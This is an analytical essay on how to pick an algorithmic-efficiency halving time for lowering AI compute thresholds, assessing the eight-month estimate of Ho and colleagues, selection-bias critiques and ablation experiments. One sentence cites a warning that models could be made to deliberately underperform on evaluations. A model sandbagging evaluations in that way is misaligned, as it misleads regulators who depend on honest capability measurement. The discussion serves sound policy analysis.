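# Choosing an algorithmic progress estimate to index a declining compute threshold

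## What a declining compute threshold needs from an efficiency estimate

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which an AI law places duties on a model or on the company that made it. The threshold applies to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that one Nvidia A100, a chip built for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. A thousand of them would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP.

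Researchers keep finding better ways to train models, so the compute needed for a given level of ability falls from year to year. Increasingly capable models therefore fall below a fixed threshold. One remedy is to lower the threshold on a schedule. Setting that schedule requires an estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress, meaning how fast better methods or data, rather than better chips, reduce the compute required. Published estimates differ a good deal, partly because they measure different things.

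### Two laws with compute thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk (consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page). Its provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Article 51 also directs the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lists algorithmic improvements among the developments that could make an amendment necessary.

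California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher. According to the National Law Review, it defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and places the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The state's Department of Technology must advise the Legislature each year on whether and how to update the definition. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Neither law has a formula that adjusts its threshold automatically, so someone has to decide to change it.

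Legislators chose compute largely for practical reasons. A developer can estimate it before training starts, outsiders such as cloud providers can check it, and it tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small firms. It tracks danger less closely. Heim and Koessler describe a chain of imperfect correlations from compute to loss, from loss to capabilities, and from capabilities to risk. They conclude that a threshold should serve as an initial filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and should not by itself determine which safeguards a model needs.

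### How developers train a model and measure the result

A language model acquires most of its general knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict text across an enormous collection of documents. Post-training is whatever the developer does afterwards to improve the model, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well.

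Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, expresses the same quantity on another scale.

Benchmarks are closer to exams. One well-known example, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

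As compute grows, loss falls smoothly along curves called scaling laws, but task scores can jump. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article on the Institute for Law and AI's site, gives the example of GPT-3. Smaller versions of the model scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and then performance rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

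### The indexing formula

Let T0 be the threshold on the day the schedule begins, t the number of months since then, and h the halving time, the number of months in which the compute needed for a fixed performance falls by half. The threshold at time t is

T(t) = T0 × 2^(−t/h)

With T0 at 10^26 FLOP and h at 8 months, the threshold after one year is 10^26 × 2^(−1.5), or about 3.5 × 10^25.

Many researchers instead state the rate as an annual factor F, meaning that after a year the same performance needs 1/F as much compute. If h is the halving time in months, then F = 2^(12/h) and h = 12 / log2(F). For example, a halving time of 8 months is a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8 a year, and a factor of 6 a year is a halving time of 12 / 2.58, or about 4.6 months.

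| Halving time (months) | Annual factor | Share of the threshold left after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.7 | 59% |
| 12 | 2 | 50% |
| 8 | 2.8 | 35% |
| 6 | 4 | 25% |
| 4.6 | 6 | 17% |
| 3.6 | 10 | 10% |

An error in the estimated halving time changes the annual factor more when the true time is shorter than estimated than when it is longer by the same amount. An estimate of 8 months gives an annual factor of 2.8. If the true halving time is 6 months, the factor rises to 4, but if it is 10 months, the factor falls only to 2.3.

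The formula is meant to keep the threshold covering models with the same capability. Suppose a model needed T0 FLOP to reach some worrying level of ability when the law took effect. If better methods halve that requirement every h months, the threshold must also halve every h months to keep covering models at that level. If the threshold stays at T0, then after t months a developer can stay just below it with a model that would have taken T0 × 2^(t/h) FLOP under the old methods. With an eight-month halving time, that is 8 times T0 after two years.

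California's threshold of 10^26 operations already seems to miss some frontier models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that the company used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

The indexing formula suits a legislature that wants to catch a particular capability every year, whoever builds it, but not every law has this purpose. In its questions and answers on the AI Act, the European Commission explains that the systemic-risk class is for models that are among the most advanced at a given time, and that the models in it may change as the state of the art moves and society adapts. A threshold meant to follow the leading models might have to rise. When Heim and Koessler wrote, the compute in large training runs was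 growing about fourfold a year, and both of their examples of a self-adjusting threshold (one tied to the highest-compute model, the other set at a tenth of that model's compute) would have gone up.

### Four choices the formula leaves open

A halving time means little until someone specifies which performance stays fixed, and in whose models.

An efficiency estimate can measure progress by loss or by task performance. Loss scales smoothly and is easier to measure, so it gives a cleaner rate. But a legislature worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons is concerned with specific tasks, and a rate derived from loss applies to those tasks only if models with equal loss have roughly equal ability. Benchmarks come closer to measuring that ability, but when a score jumps, the measured rate can depend on which part of the scale is used.

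The legislature also has to decide whether the rate should describe pretraining alone or the finished model. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A rate based on pretraining loss therefore leaves out every improvement made in that stage. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training methods can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute.

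The efficiency estimate should also cover the same kinds of training compute that the law counts. If the law counts post-training compute, a rate that covers only pretraining describes only part of what the threshold measures. Recital 111 of the EU Act includes compute used for synthetic data and fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, because scaling laws are based on pretraining compute, fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total (14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of), and re-measuring every fine-tuned version would be a heavy burden. The 1% figure dates from 2024 and is risky to apply to models for which reinforcement learning has become a full second stage of training.

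Regulators also have to choose whose efficiency the threshold should follow. The same threshold applies to everyone, but developers differ in how well they use their compute, and the leaders keep many of their methods secret. If the threshold falls at the best developer's rate, it will eventually cover ordinary developers' models that are well short of the capability the law is meant to address. If it falls at a typical developer's rate and the leaders are improving faster, they will eventually be able to reach that capability with less compute than the threshold. For a law about catastrophic risk, the second error seems worse to me, but that depends on how much harm each error does, which no measurement of efficiency can settle.

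The last choice is between catch-up progress and progress at the largest training runs. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to reach a capability that some model has already reached. Progress at the largest runs is the gain that new methods bring to developers working at the limit of available compute. The two can differ because some innovations are scale-dependent, meaning their benefit changes with the amount of compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design might save a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

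To keep catching models with a fixed capability as the frontier moves on, a threshold needs to fall at the catch-up rate, the rate at which the compute needed to reach that capability declines. But as the threshold falls, the training runs near it get smaller, and a method that saved a great deal of compute at 10^26 FLOP may save less at 10^24. A single constant h assumes that the rate is the same at every scale.

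### Arguments over lowering a threshold as efficiency improves

The case for lowering a compute threshold is that it is meant to track capabilities. Heim and Koessler accept that a threshold falling at the pace of efficiency improvements would keep corresponding to a given level of capabilities. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points to earlier technologies where regulators updated definitions so slowly that the definitions became useless or even counterproductive. Under an eight-month halving time, a threshold that officials revisit once a year is 2.8 times too high by each review.

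However, a declining threshold burdens smaller developers. Efficiency gains put a given capability within reach of start-ups and universities, and a threshold that falls with those gains will cover them too. Falling hardware prices strengthen this effect. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run at about $70 million in 2024, and cite a finding that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If the threshold also halved every eight months, a run at the threshold would cost about $18 million after one year. Cheaper chips don't change how much compute a capability requires, so they don't justify lowering the threshold further, but they do increase the number of developers above it.

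David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, raised this objection in November 2026. He argued that a proposed federal cutoff of 10^25 FLOP would burden smaller firms with costs that rich laboratories could absorb, as reported in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The article compared the cutoff with a figure of about 10^27 FLOP for leading models, which is a hundred times higher. Kaplan's disclosure a few days later makes the gap look much smaller for at least one leading developer.

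A law can also address the burden separately. Under California's revenue test, a small company whose model crossed a lowered threshold would still escape the heaviest duties. A test based on the cost of the model works less well with an index. Senate Bill 1047, an earlier California bill vetoed by the governor, would have covered models above 10^26 operations only if the compute cost more than $100 million. If its compute threshold had declined while the dollar figure stayed fixed, the dollar figure alone would soon have determined which models were covered.

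Heim and Koessler argue that a constant capability need not mean a constant risk. Society may get better at defending itself, or AI may help defenders more than attackers. Regulators may also learn that models they had covered as a precaution are fairly harmless. Any of these would justify lowering the threshold more slowly, or even raising it. In their view, efficiency improvements set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold may need to fall. This is a good argument for letting a regulator override the schedule, which Heim and Koessler want even where a threshold moves automatically. It is a weaker argument for having no schedule, because increasingly capable models would then fall below the threshold whether or not anyone had found them safer.

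Some proposals would build the adjustment into the unit of measurement by using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a base year. A law could then set the threshold at, say, 10^25 FLOP of 2023-level effective compute, much as it might state a sum in 2023 dollars. In the notation above, a model trained with C operations at time t has effective compute C × 2^(t/h). This exceeds T0 exactly when C exceeds T(t), so a fixed threshold in effective compute is equivalent to a declining threshold in ordinary compute.

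*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute or agreed performance metric to anchor it to, and that it would miss changes in risk, such as those from new protective measures. Heim and Koessler recommend against using it in regulation for now. They add that a model's effective compute becomes known only after training, that checking it may require a company's proprietary information, and that publishing it could reveal how far the company's methods have advanced.

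Those additional objections apply when someone must work out effective compute model by model. A schedule written into law avoids most of them because the developer looks up the threshold for the date and counts operations as before. This fits the criteria for California's annual review, which favour simple definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The law would have to say which date counts, because at an eight-month halving time the threshold drops by 29% during a four-month training run. The disagreement over the performance metric remains, but legislators settle it for every developer at once when they pick h.

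### Tests for a candidate rate

Above all, the estimate needs to measure the kind of progress the law is concerned with. Even a careful estimate is unsuitable if, for instance, it tracks pretraining loss when the law is about what finished models can do.

Precision matters more here than in most uses of such estimates because the formula compounds the error each year. If one estimate of the annual factor is twice another, the thresholds they produce differ by a factor of 8 after three years. Researchers usually report a confidence interval, the range of values compatible with their data at a stated level such as 90%, and a legislature needs this interval as much as the central estimate.

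An efficiency estimate may not apply beyond the models, developers and amounts of compute it covers. A rate measured on small models may not hold near 10^26 FLOP, and one measured on published models may miss unpublished advances at the leading companies. An estimate may also become outdated, because it is based on existing models while the threshold applies to later ones, and progress may speed up or slow down in between.

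The companies that a threshold regulates hold much of the evidence about efficiency, and they would benefit from a slower measured rate because it would keep the threshold higher for longer. Heim and Koessler warn that developers could choose favourable evaluations or deliberately make a model underperform on them. An estimate that outsiders can reproduce from public models gives developers less room to do this than one that depends on a company's unpublished figures.

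## The eight-month estimate for language model pretraining

A widely quoted estimate of the rate of progress in language models is a halving time of about eight months. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed models published between 2012 and 2023. Most of the researchers worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and others at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They used published results and released their data and code, so outsiders can repeat the analysis. The estimate covers only pretraining and is far less certain than it may appear.

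### Adding time to a scaling law

The method, which two of the team had earlier used for image recognition, starts from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) in the training dataset. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became. The term with N is the error from the model's limited size, and the term with D is the error from limited data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these errors shrink as the model and the dataset grow, respectively.

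This law takes no account of dates. It predicts the same loss for a 2015 model and a 2023 model with equal N and D. To allow for better methods, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially. If Y is the number of years since a reference year, then

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × Y) and D_eff = D × e^(g_D × Y)

where g_N and g_D are yearly growth rates. A later model thus performs like a larger one from the reference year, trained on more text. Putting these quantities into the scaling law gives

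L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−a × Y) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b × Y)

The regression estimates a, b, α and β from the data, and the growth rates are then g_N = a/α and g_D = b/β. Each division converts a yearly fall in error into the growth in parameters or data that would have produced the same fall. Misestimating α or β therefore distorts the measured rate of progress.

A growth rate g corresponds to a doubling time of ln 2 / g. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so compute is roughly 6 × N × D, and the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. In terms of doubling times,

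1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months. After 8 months, a developer would need half as much actual compute to reach the same loss, so T_C is the halving time h in the indexing formula.

The real fit is much more lopsided than this example. In the revised paper that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues presented at NeurIPS, α is 0.083 and a is −0.001, so parameters brought no measurable gain in efficiency. β is 0.030 and b is 0.038, so effective data grew about 3.5-fold a year. Together these values give a halving time of about 6.6 months. But the split between parameters and data is unreliable. When the team refitted the equation to resampled data, a and b tended to move in opposite directions, and only their combined effect was reasonably stable. Anson Ho later wrote in Epoch AI's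 *The least understood driver of AI progress* that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes assigned most of the gain to parameters instead.

### Models and tests in the dataset

The regression required each model's perplexity on a common test, publication date, parameter count and training dataset size. The team collected more than 400 models from about 200 papers and tested 25 of the models themselves. About 231 models had all four figures. The tests were WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both built from Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, an older collection of newspaper text. Researchers have reported results on these tests for many years, so the team could compare old models with new ones. For the main analysis, the team removed about 50 more models by keeping at most three from any one paper, because several versions of one design add less information than the same number of independent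 models.

About 80% of the models with known training compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. The top of that range is a thousandth of the threshold in current EU law and a ten-thousandth of California's, so applying the estimate at either threshold is a long extrapolation.

Ho and colleagues also left out some kinds of model they expected to scale differently, such as models that look up stored text, compressed models and distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the original BERT model's capabilities using 3% of the training compute. A developer could use distillation to stay under a threshold, but the eight-month figure does not include those gains.

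Perplexity also depends on how researchers prepare the text. Ho and colleagues cite a case in which switching from whole words to parts of words lowered an older model's perplexity by about 30%. In another, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data lowered a model's WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59. If researchers gradually adopted more favourable practices, the regression would include some of the resulting improvement in its estimate of algorithmic progress. The team responds that a year of measured progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, which is more than they think changes in testing could plausibly produce year after year. That is a fair defence of the long-run average, but a shorter period could still include a one-time jump, and the team accepts that the change in word-splitting may exaggerate progress around the time of the first GPT models.

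### Choosing among about 90 specifications

The equation above is one of several ways to describe progress. Progress might improve the use of data but not of parameters, happen at different speeds on different texts, or change the exponents. Ho and colleagues fitted 15 forms of the equation, each at six strengths of regularisation, a penalty that limits how closely the equation fits noise. They compared the resulting 90 specifications by leave-one-out cross-validation, which means fitting the equation to all the models but one, predicting the omitted model's loss, and repeating this for every model.

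The comparison is good evidence that methods improved, but it does little to show how. At their best settings, the 15 forms had average squared errors between 0.042 and 0.051, while two forms with no algorithmic progress had errors of 0.057 and 0.063. The 15 forms differ little in error, yet some imply quite different halving times.

The team's preferred form allows A and B to differ between benchmarks but uses the same exponents and rates of progress for all of them. Its predictions accounted for about 91% of the variation among held-out models. A form with a separate rate of progress for each benchmark predicted slightly better, but Ho and colleagues chose the simpler one partly because a single rate is easier to interpret. A legislature also needs a single rate, but the other form's better fit hints that the true rate may depend on the text used to measure it.

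They rejected an even simpler equation that used total compute in place of N and D. It gave halving times of roughly one to five months and predicted held-out models poorly. It also implied that a one-parameter model trained on 10^24 tokens would perform as well as a 10^12-parameter model trained on 10^12 tokens.

### Several intervals from one study

The study exists in two versions, and each reports one interval for the preferred form and another for a pool of specifications.

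| Version and method | Central halving time (months) | Interval (months) | Stated level | Interval as an annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 preprint, preferred form | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 | 95% | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| March 2024 preprint, ten best specifications pooled | 7.8 | 1.5 to 17.6 | 95% | 1.6 to 256 |
| NeurIPS version, preferred form | 6.1 | 3.3 to 11.3 | 90% | 2.1 to 12 |
| NeurIPS version, pooled across forms | 7.5 | 1.7 to 22.5 | 90% in the abstract, 95% in the results | 1.4 to 133 |

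Both abstracts round the central estimate to eight months. The preprint's abstract gives the preferred form's interval, "around 5 to 14 months", while the NeurIPS abstract gives the pooled interval, around 2 to 22 months. Epoch AI's own summary of the study still gives 5 to 14 months.

The team used bootstrapping to get the interval for the preferred form. They drew a new dataset at random from the original, refitted the equation, and repeated this 100 times to see how much the estimate varied. This interval reflects the uncertainty from having a limited sample of models, assuming the preferred form is correct. Pooling the estimates from several forms gives a wider interval because it adds the uncertainty about which form is correct. The forms performed almost equally well in cross-validation, so the pooled interval is the better one for a legislature to use.

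Between the two versions, the team rechecked the data and corrected errors. They also changed which specifications they pooled. The preprint combined the ten with the lowest prediction error, even if several shared a form, while the NeurIPS version included each form only once, at its best setting.

The change from 95% to 90% intervals makes the newer result look more precise than it is. In a footnote comparing the versions, Ho and colleagues give ranges of 2.4 to 14.8 months for the preferred form and 0.9 to 24.6 for the pool. They do not state a confidence level there, but elsewhere they give almost the same range for the preferred form, 2.6 to 14.8 months, and label it as the 2.5th to 97.5th percentiles, which is a 95% interval. At the 95% level, then, the preferred form's interval widened from 4.5–14.3 months to about 2.4–14.8. The footnote also suggests that the disputed pooled interval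 of 1.7 to 22.5 months is a 90% interval, as labeled in the abstract, and that the 95% label in the results is a mistake.

Ho and colleagues doubt the fastest rates in these ranges and say they report them for transparency. A halving time of 1.7 months would mean that the compute needed for a given loss fell 133-fold in a year. The slow end is easier to believe because it is closer to what they found when they compared two earlier models, Megatron-LM and ALiBi, with later models that matched their loss. The compute required had halved every 11.7 and 16.6 months, respectively. This check needs no scaling law, but it depends on the choice of reference model and on a handful of later models with known compute, so they did not rely on it.

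Variations on the preferred form instead gave shorter estimates. The central estimate was 5.4 months when allowing for an irreducible loss, 5.5 when allowing for vocabulary size, and 4.5 when modelling the similarity between models from the same paper. Eight months therefore lies between two groups of results that disagree.

### What a drafter who writes "eight months" has to specify

The central estimates in the two versions are 6.1, 7.5, 7.8 and 8.4 months, so a drafter citing the study has to name the version and method as well as the number. After three years, a threshold that halved every 6.1 months would be about a third of one that halved every 8.4 months. If the law tied the schedule to the study's latest preferred estimate, the revision would have sped up the decline by more than a third, even though it only corrected the data and developers were not improving any faster. Writing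 a fixed number into the law avoids this, but any error would remain until someone amended the law.

A drafter also has to choose a point within the interval. The central estimate makes sense only if a threshold that falls too fast is about as bad as one that falls too slowly. Whichever point the drafter chooses, the law should state the interval and its confidence level.

Lowering the threshold at this study's rate would hold constant how well a model predicts text from Wikipedia and old newspapers, not how well it performs any dangerous task. The dataset covers only developers who published enough detail to be included, and the regression measures their average progress over time rather than the progress of the most efficient company.

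The study's measure of training data also differs from what a law would count. Developers sometimes train on the same text several times, and each pass uses more compute. A law that counts operations would include every pass, but the study's preferred estimate, which is the best-known halving time, uses only the size of the dataset. When Ho and colleagues counted all the tokens processed in training, the central halving time dropped to 3.0 months, with a 95% range of 0.9 to 22.0. When they also assumed a single pass wherever a paper gave no number, they got 1.7 months and a range that included no progress at all. They reasonably distrust these figures, because repeated text improves a model less with each pass and some papers in the study report hundreds of passes. A version that allowed for diminishing returns, with the same single-pass assumption, gave 5.8 months, close to the main result.

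### A 22,000-fold gain that nobody observed

If the compute requirement halves every 7.5 months, it falls by a factor of about 22,000 in nine years. Ho and colleagues give this as their estimate of the total gain from 2014 to 2023, but warn that it is a naive extrapolation. They found no gain of 22,000, or even 10,000, between any two models in their dataset with the same performance. They would not expect to find one, since early researchers probably did not train models with enough compute to allow such a large saving. But without direct observations, they are still cautious about extending the trend over many years. The total is also very sensitive to the rate, and would exceed 200,000 over the same nine years with the preferred form's halving time of 6.1 months.

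Ho and colleagues are also cautious because the benefit of an innovation can depend on scale. For instance, the recurrent networks that dominated language modelling before 2017 can be more efficient than newer designs at small scales. They therefore say their results are not compelling evidence that an extremely small model using every modern technique could match a much larger one. In later experiments, researchers have tried to reconstruct the 22,000-fold gain from individual innovations.

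The transformer, which researchers introduced in 2017 and which underlies almost all current language models, had an estimated compute-equivalent gain of 9.6 (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5). This means developers using older designs would have needed about 9.6 times as much compute to reach the same loss. Ho and colleagues put this at around 23% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of progress. By a rough calculation, the gain over nine years without the transformer would be about 2,300-fold, which corresponds to a halving time of nearly 10 months. An eight-month schedule therefore relies partly on occasional further advances as large as the transformer.

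The regression also assumes a constant rate of progress. To test this, the team allowed a single change in the rate and tried placing it at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was somewhat faster after the change in every case, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but noted that their test was too weak to rule out a smaller one. The study therefore gives a legislature little guidance on whether h should change over the life of a schedule. It also cannot detect short-term changes in the rate, which Ho and colleagues say should be studied through experiments.

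### Selection bias from developers' choices of compute

Developers used both more compute and better algorithms over time, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge makes the two contributions hard to separate. Whitfill (2025) raised a related problem in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The regression assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. If some have better methods, and this affects how much compute or training data they choose to use, the estimated rate will be biased no matter how many models the regression includes.

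Whitfill works through a simplified case in which only data limits performance and the irreducible loss is zero. Taking logarithms of the scaling law then gives

ln L = ln B − β × ln D − b × Y − β × ε

where ε stands for how much better or worse a developer's methods are than the average for that date. The regression has no measure of ε. Suppose that developers with the largest datasets also tend to have the best methods. Their low losses come partly from ε, but the regression credits all of it to data, so the estimate of β comes out too high. A doubling of data then looks more valuable than it is, a year of better methods looks equivalent to fewer doublings, and the estimate of progress, b/β, is too low. The true halving time would be shorter than the study found, and a threshold based on the study would fall too slowly.

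If the best developers use less data than their rivals, the bias is reversed, and the threshold would fall too fast. Whitfill finds both patterns plausible. Companies with strong data engineering may also be strong in algorithms, but a company whose methods are good enough to lead the market with a modest dataset has little reason to pay for a huge one.

To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill ran simulations using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data. In the simulations, the true rate of progress was 45% a year, which halves data requirements about every 18 months. With a correlation of 0.5 between dataset size and the quality of methods, the regression returned 16.5% a year, a halving time of about 50 months. With a correlation of −0.5, it returned 93% a year, a halving time of about 9 months, which is close to the published estimate. Whitfill cautions that the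 exact numbers depend on how widely developers are assumed to differ.

Whitfill also gives a rough estimate of the size of the bias. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed and vary only model and dataset size have put β at about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' regression put it at about 0.04. If the experimental value is right and the rest of the regression holds, their study overstates the rate of progress about ninefold. The halving time would be six years instead of eight months, and the annual factor would be only about 1.12.

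There are good reasons not to put that number into a law. Whitfill calls the argument a first pass and notes that the two estimates of β could differ for many reasons besides selection. Ho and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the compute range of most of their models, where it is hard to distinguish the 2022 scaling law from Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 law. The exponent in the 2020 law was about 0.048, close to what the regression implies, and it too came from controlled training experiments. A low exponent is therefore weak evidence of selection. A six-year halving time is also hard to reconcile with the direct comparisons to Megatron-LM and ALiBi, which gave halving times of 12 to 17 months without estimating β, though from very few models.

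Later data support Whitfill's premise that developers differ in efficiency, but do not settle the direction of the bias. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, instead of loss. In their results, the most efficient developer needed about a sixtieth of the compute that small developers needed for the same score. Even within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency made 41 times better use of compute than those at the 10th. Developers of larger models appeared less efficient, which would make measured progress too fast, but the relationship was not statistically significant. Developers also chose their own compute in this regression, so selection could have affected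 its results as well.

In February 2026 Anson Ho responded in Epoch AI's newsletter, conceding that the argument was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of the 2024 study. Ho still defended the broader claim that compute requirements fall several-fold each year, because different methods and individual comparisons between old and new models all point to rapid progress. This evidence gives the claim only limited support, since Ho also says that the main methods share similar weaknesses. An appendix restates the 2024 result as a factor of 3 a year with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64, which corresponds to halving times between about 2 and 20 months. The new interval reflects updated data. Whitfill had also found a bug in the study's code, but fixing it changed the numbers little. None of these intervals accounts for the selection bias, because bootstrapping measures how much an estimate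 varies between samples and cannot detect an error common to all of them.

Whitfill suggests two ways around the problem. Researchers could look for something that changed how much compute developers used without affecting the quality of their algorithms, such as an outside shock to chip supply. Or they could run experiments in which they assign both the compute and the algorithms.

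## Experiments that rebuild the gains one innovation at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with older and newer methods to test whether known innovations add up to the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had inferred from published results.

### Testing components in a small model

The team started from a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. In each test, called an ablation, they swapped one component for an older equivalent, retrained the model and compared how much compute the two versions needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. A Transformer needs about 10^15 FLOP to reach that loss.

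Most components saved little. Rotary encoding, a newer way of representing word order, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44. The SwiGLU activation function reduced it by a factor of 1.17, and the choice of learning-rate schedule, which controls the size of the training steps, made a difference of less than 5%. The two largest savings were a factor of 1.87 from moving the normalisation step that keeps the network's internal values stable, and a factor of 1.67 from replacing a simple optimiser with a newer one called AdamW.

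The savings also overlap. When the team reversed four of these changes at once, they expected a factor of 3.55 from multiplying the separate results, but measured only 1.33. They also compared the modern Transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the recurrent design that was standard before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component may work worse in a new design than in its original one. Multiplying the savings reported for individual innovations is therefore likely to overstate progress.

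Some innovations are hard to test in such small models, so the team took estimates from other research. They allowed a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token), 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The combined factor was still only about 76, or roughly 1/290 of 22,000.

### Two gains that grow with compute

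To look for the rest, the team trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. They used the same text for both and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They then fitted a curve to the best loss each design reached with a given amount of compute C:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here 1.9 is the estimated irreducible loss. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a Transformer resembling the 2017 original and 0.093 for the modern Transformer.

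The small difference between the exponents 0.067 and 0.093 has a large effect. To match a modern Transformer trained with C operations, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The factor the Transformer saves therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. A factor of 8 at 10^15 FLOP would be in the thousands by 10^22 FLOP. The two Transformer curves are almost parallel, so the smaller changes made since 2017 reduce compute by about the same factor in large runs as in small ones.

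The second change is how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training data. Kaplan and colleagues advised in 2020 that most additional compute should go into a bigger model. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this in 2022 with the Chinchilla scaling rule, which gives far more weight to data. Gundlach and colleagues used Hoffmann's published scaling law to calculate the benefit, without training any models. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the two rules perform about equally well at 10^20 FLOP, and the benefit of the newer rule grows with compute above that.

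At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the team's figure for a 2023 compute budget, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, the rebalancing 3.7 and everything else about 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of roughly 3,360, and the first two, which depend on scale, account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. The team says better data, better tokenisation, many small innovations or an error in their exponents could explain the gap.

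Other researchers have also found that some methods help only in large models. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues tested several advances in a small model. Those they had classed as compute-dependent had no effect or made the model slightly worse, while the others helped at every scale they tried.

The figure of 3,360 is much less certain than the finding that some gains grow with scale. As Anson Ho noted in Epoch AI's newsletter, the LSTM runs all used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the team had to extrapolate by about five orders of magnitude. When they varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Their first version put the total at 6,930, about twice the revised figure. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better training settings might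 also narrow the gap.

The total could also be too low. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts models give 2-fold savings at any scale, but Forethought points to two other studies that estimated savings of 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 20-fold at 10^20. Using 7 instead of 2 would raise the total to about 11,800. Still, the two scale-dependent changes supplied most of the gain in every variation the team tried. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) regard the study as conclusive evidence against treating algorithmic progress as a single multiplier at every scale.

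### Converting the total to a halving time

Gundlach and colleagues spread the 3,360-fold gain over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023. That is a factor of 2.1 a year, or a halving time of 11.3 months. The range from 485 to 35,860 corresponds to halving times from 14.8 down to 8.7 months.

They compare their factor of 2.1 a year with the 2.83 implied by Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time. But the two figures cover different periods. The 2.1 spreads a 3,360-fold gain over 11 years, while Ho and colleagues date their 22,000-fold gain to 2014–2023. Over 11 years, a 22,000-fold gain is a factor of only 2.5 a year, or a halving time of 9.2 months. Over nine years, the halving time is 9.2 months for the 3,360-fold gain and 7.5 months for the 22,000-fold gain. When both gains are spread over the same period, the experiments imply a rate about a fifth slower than the regression does.

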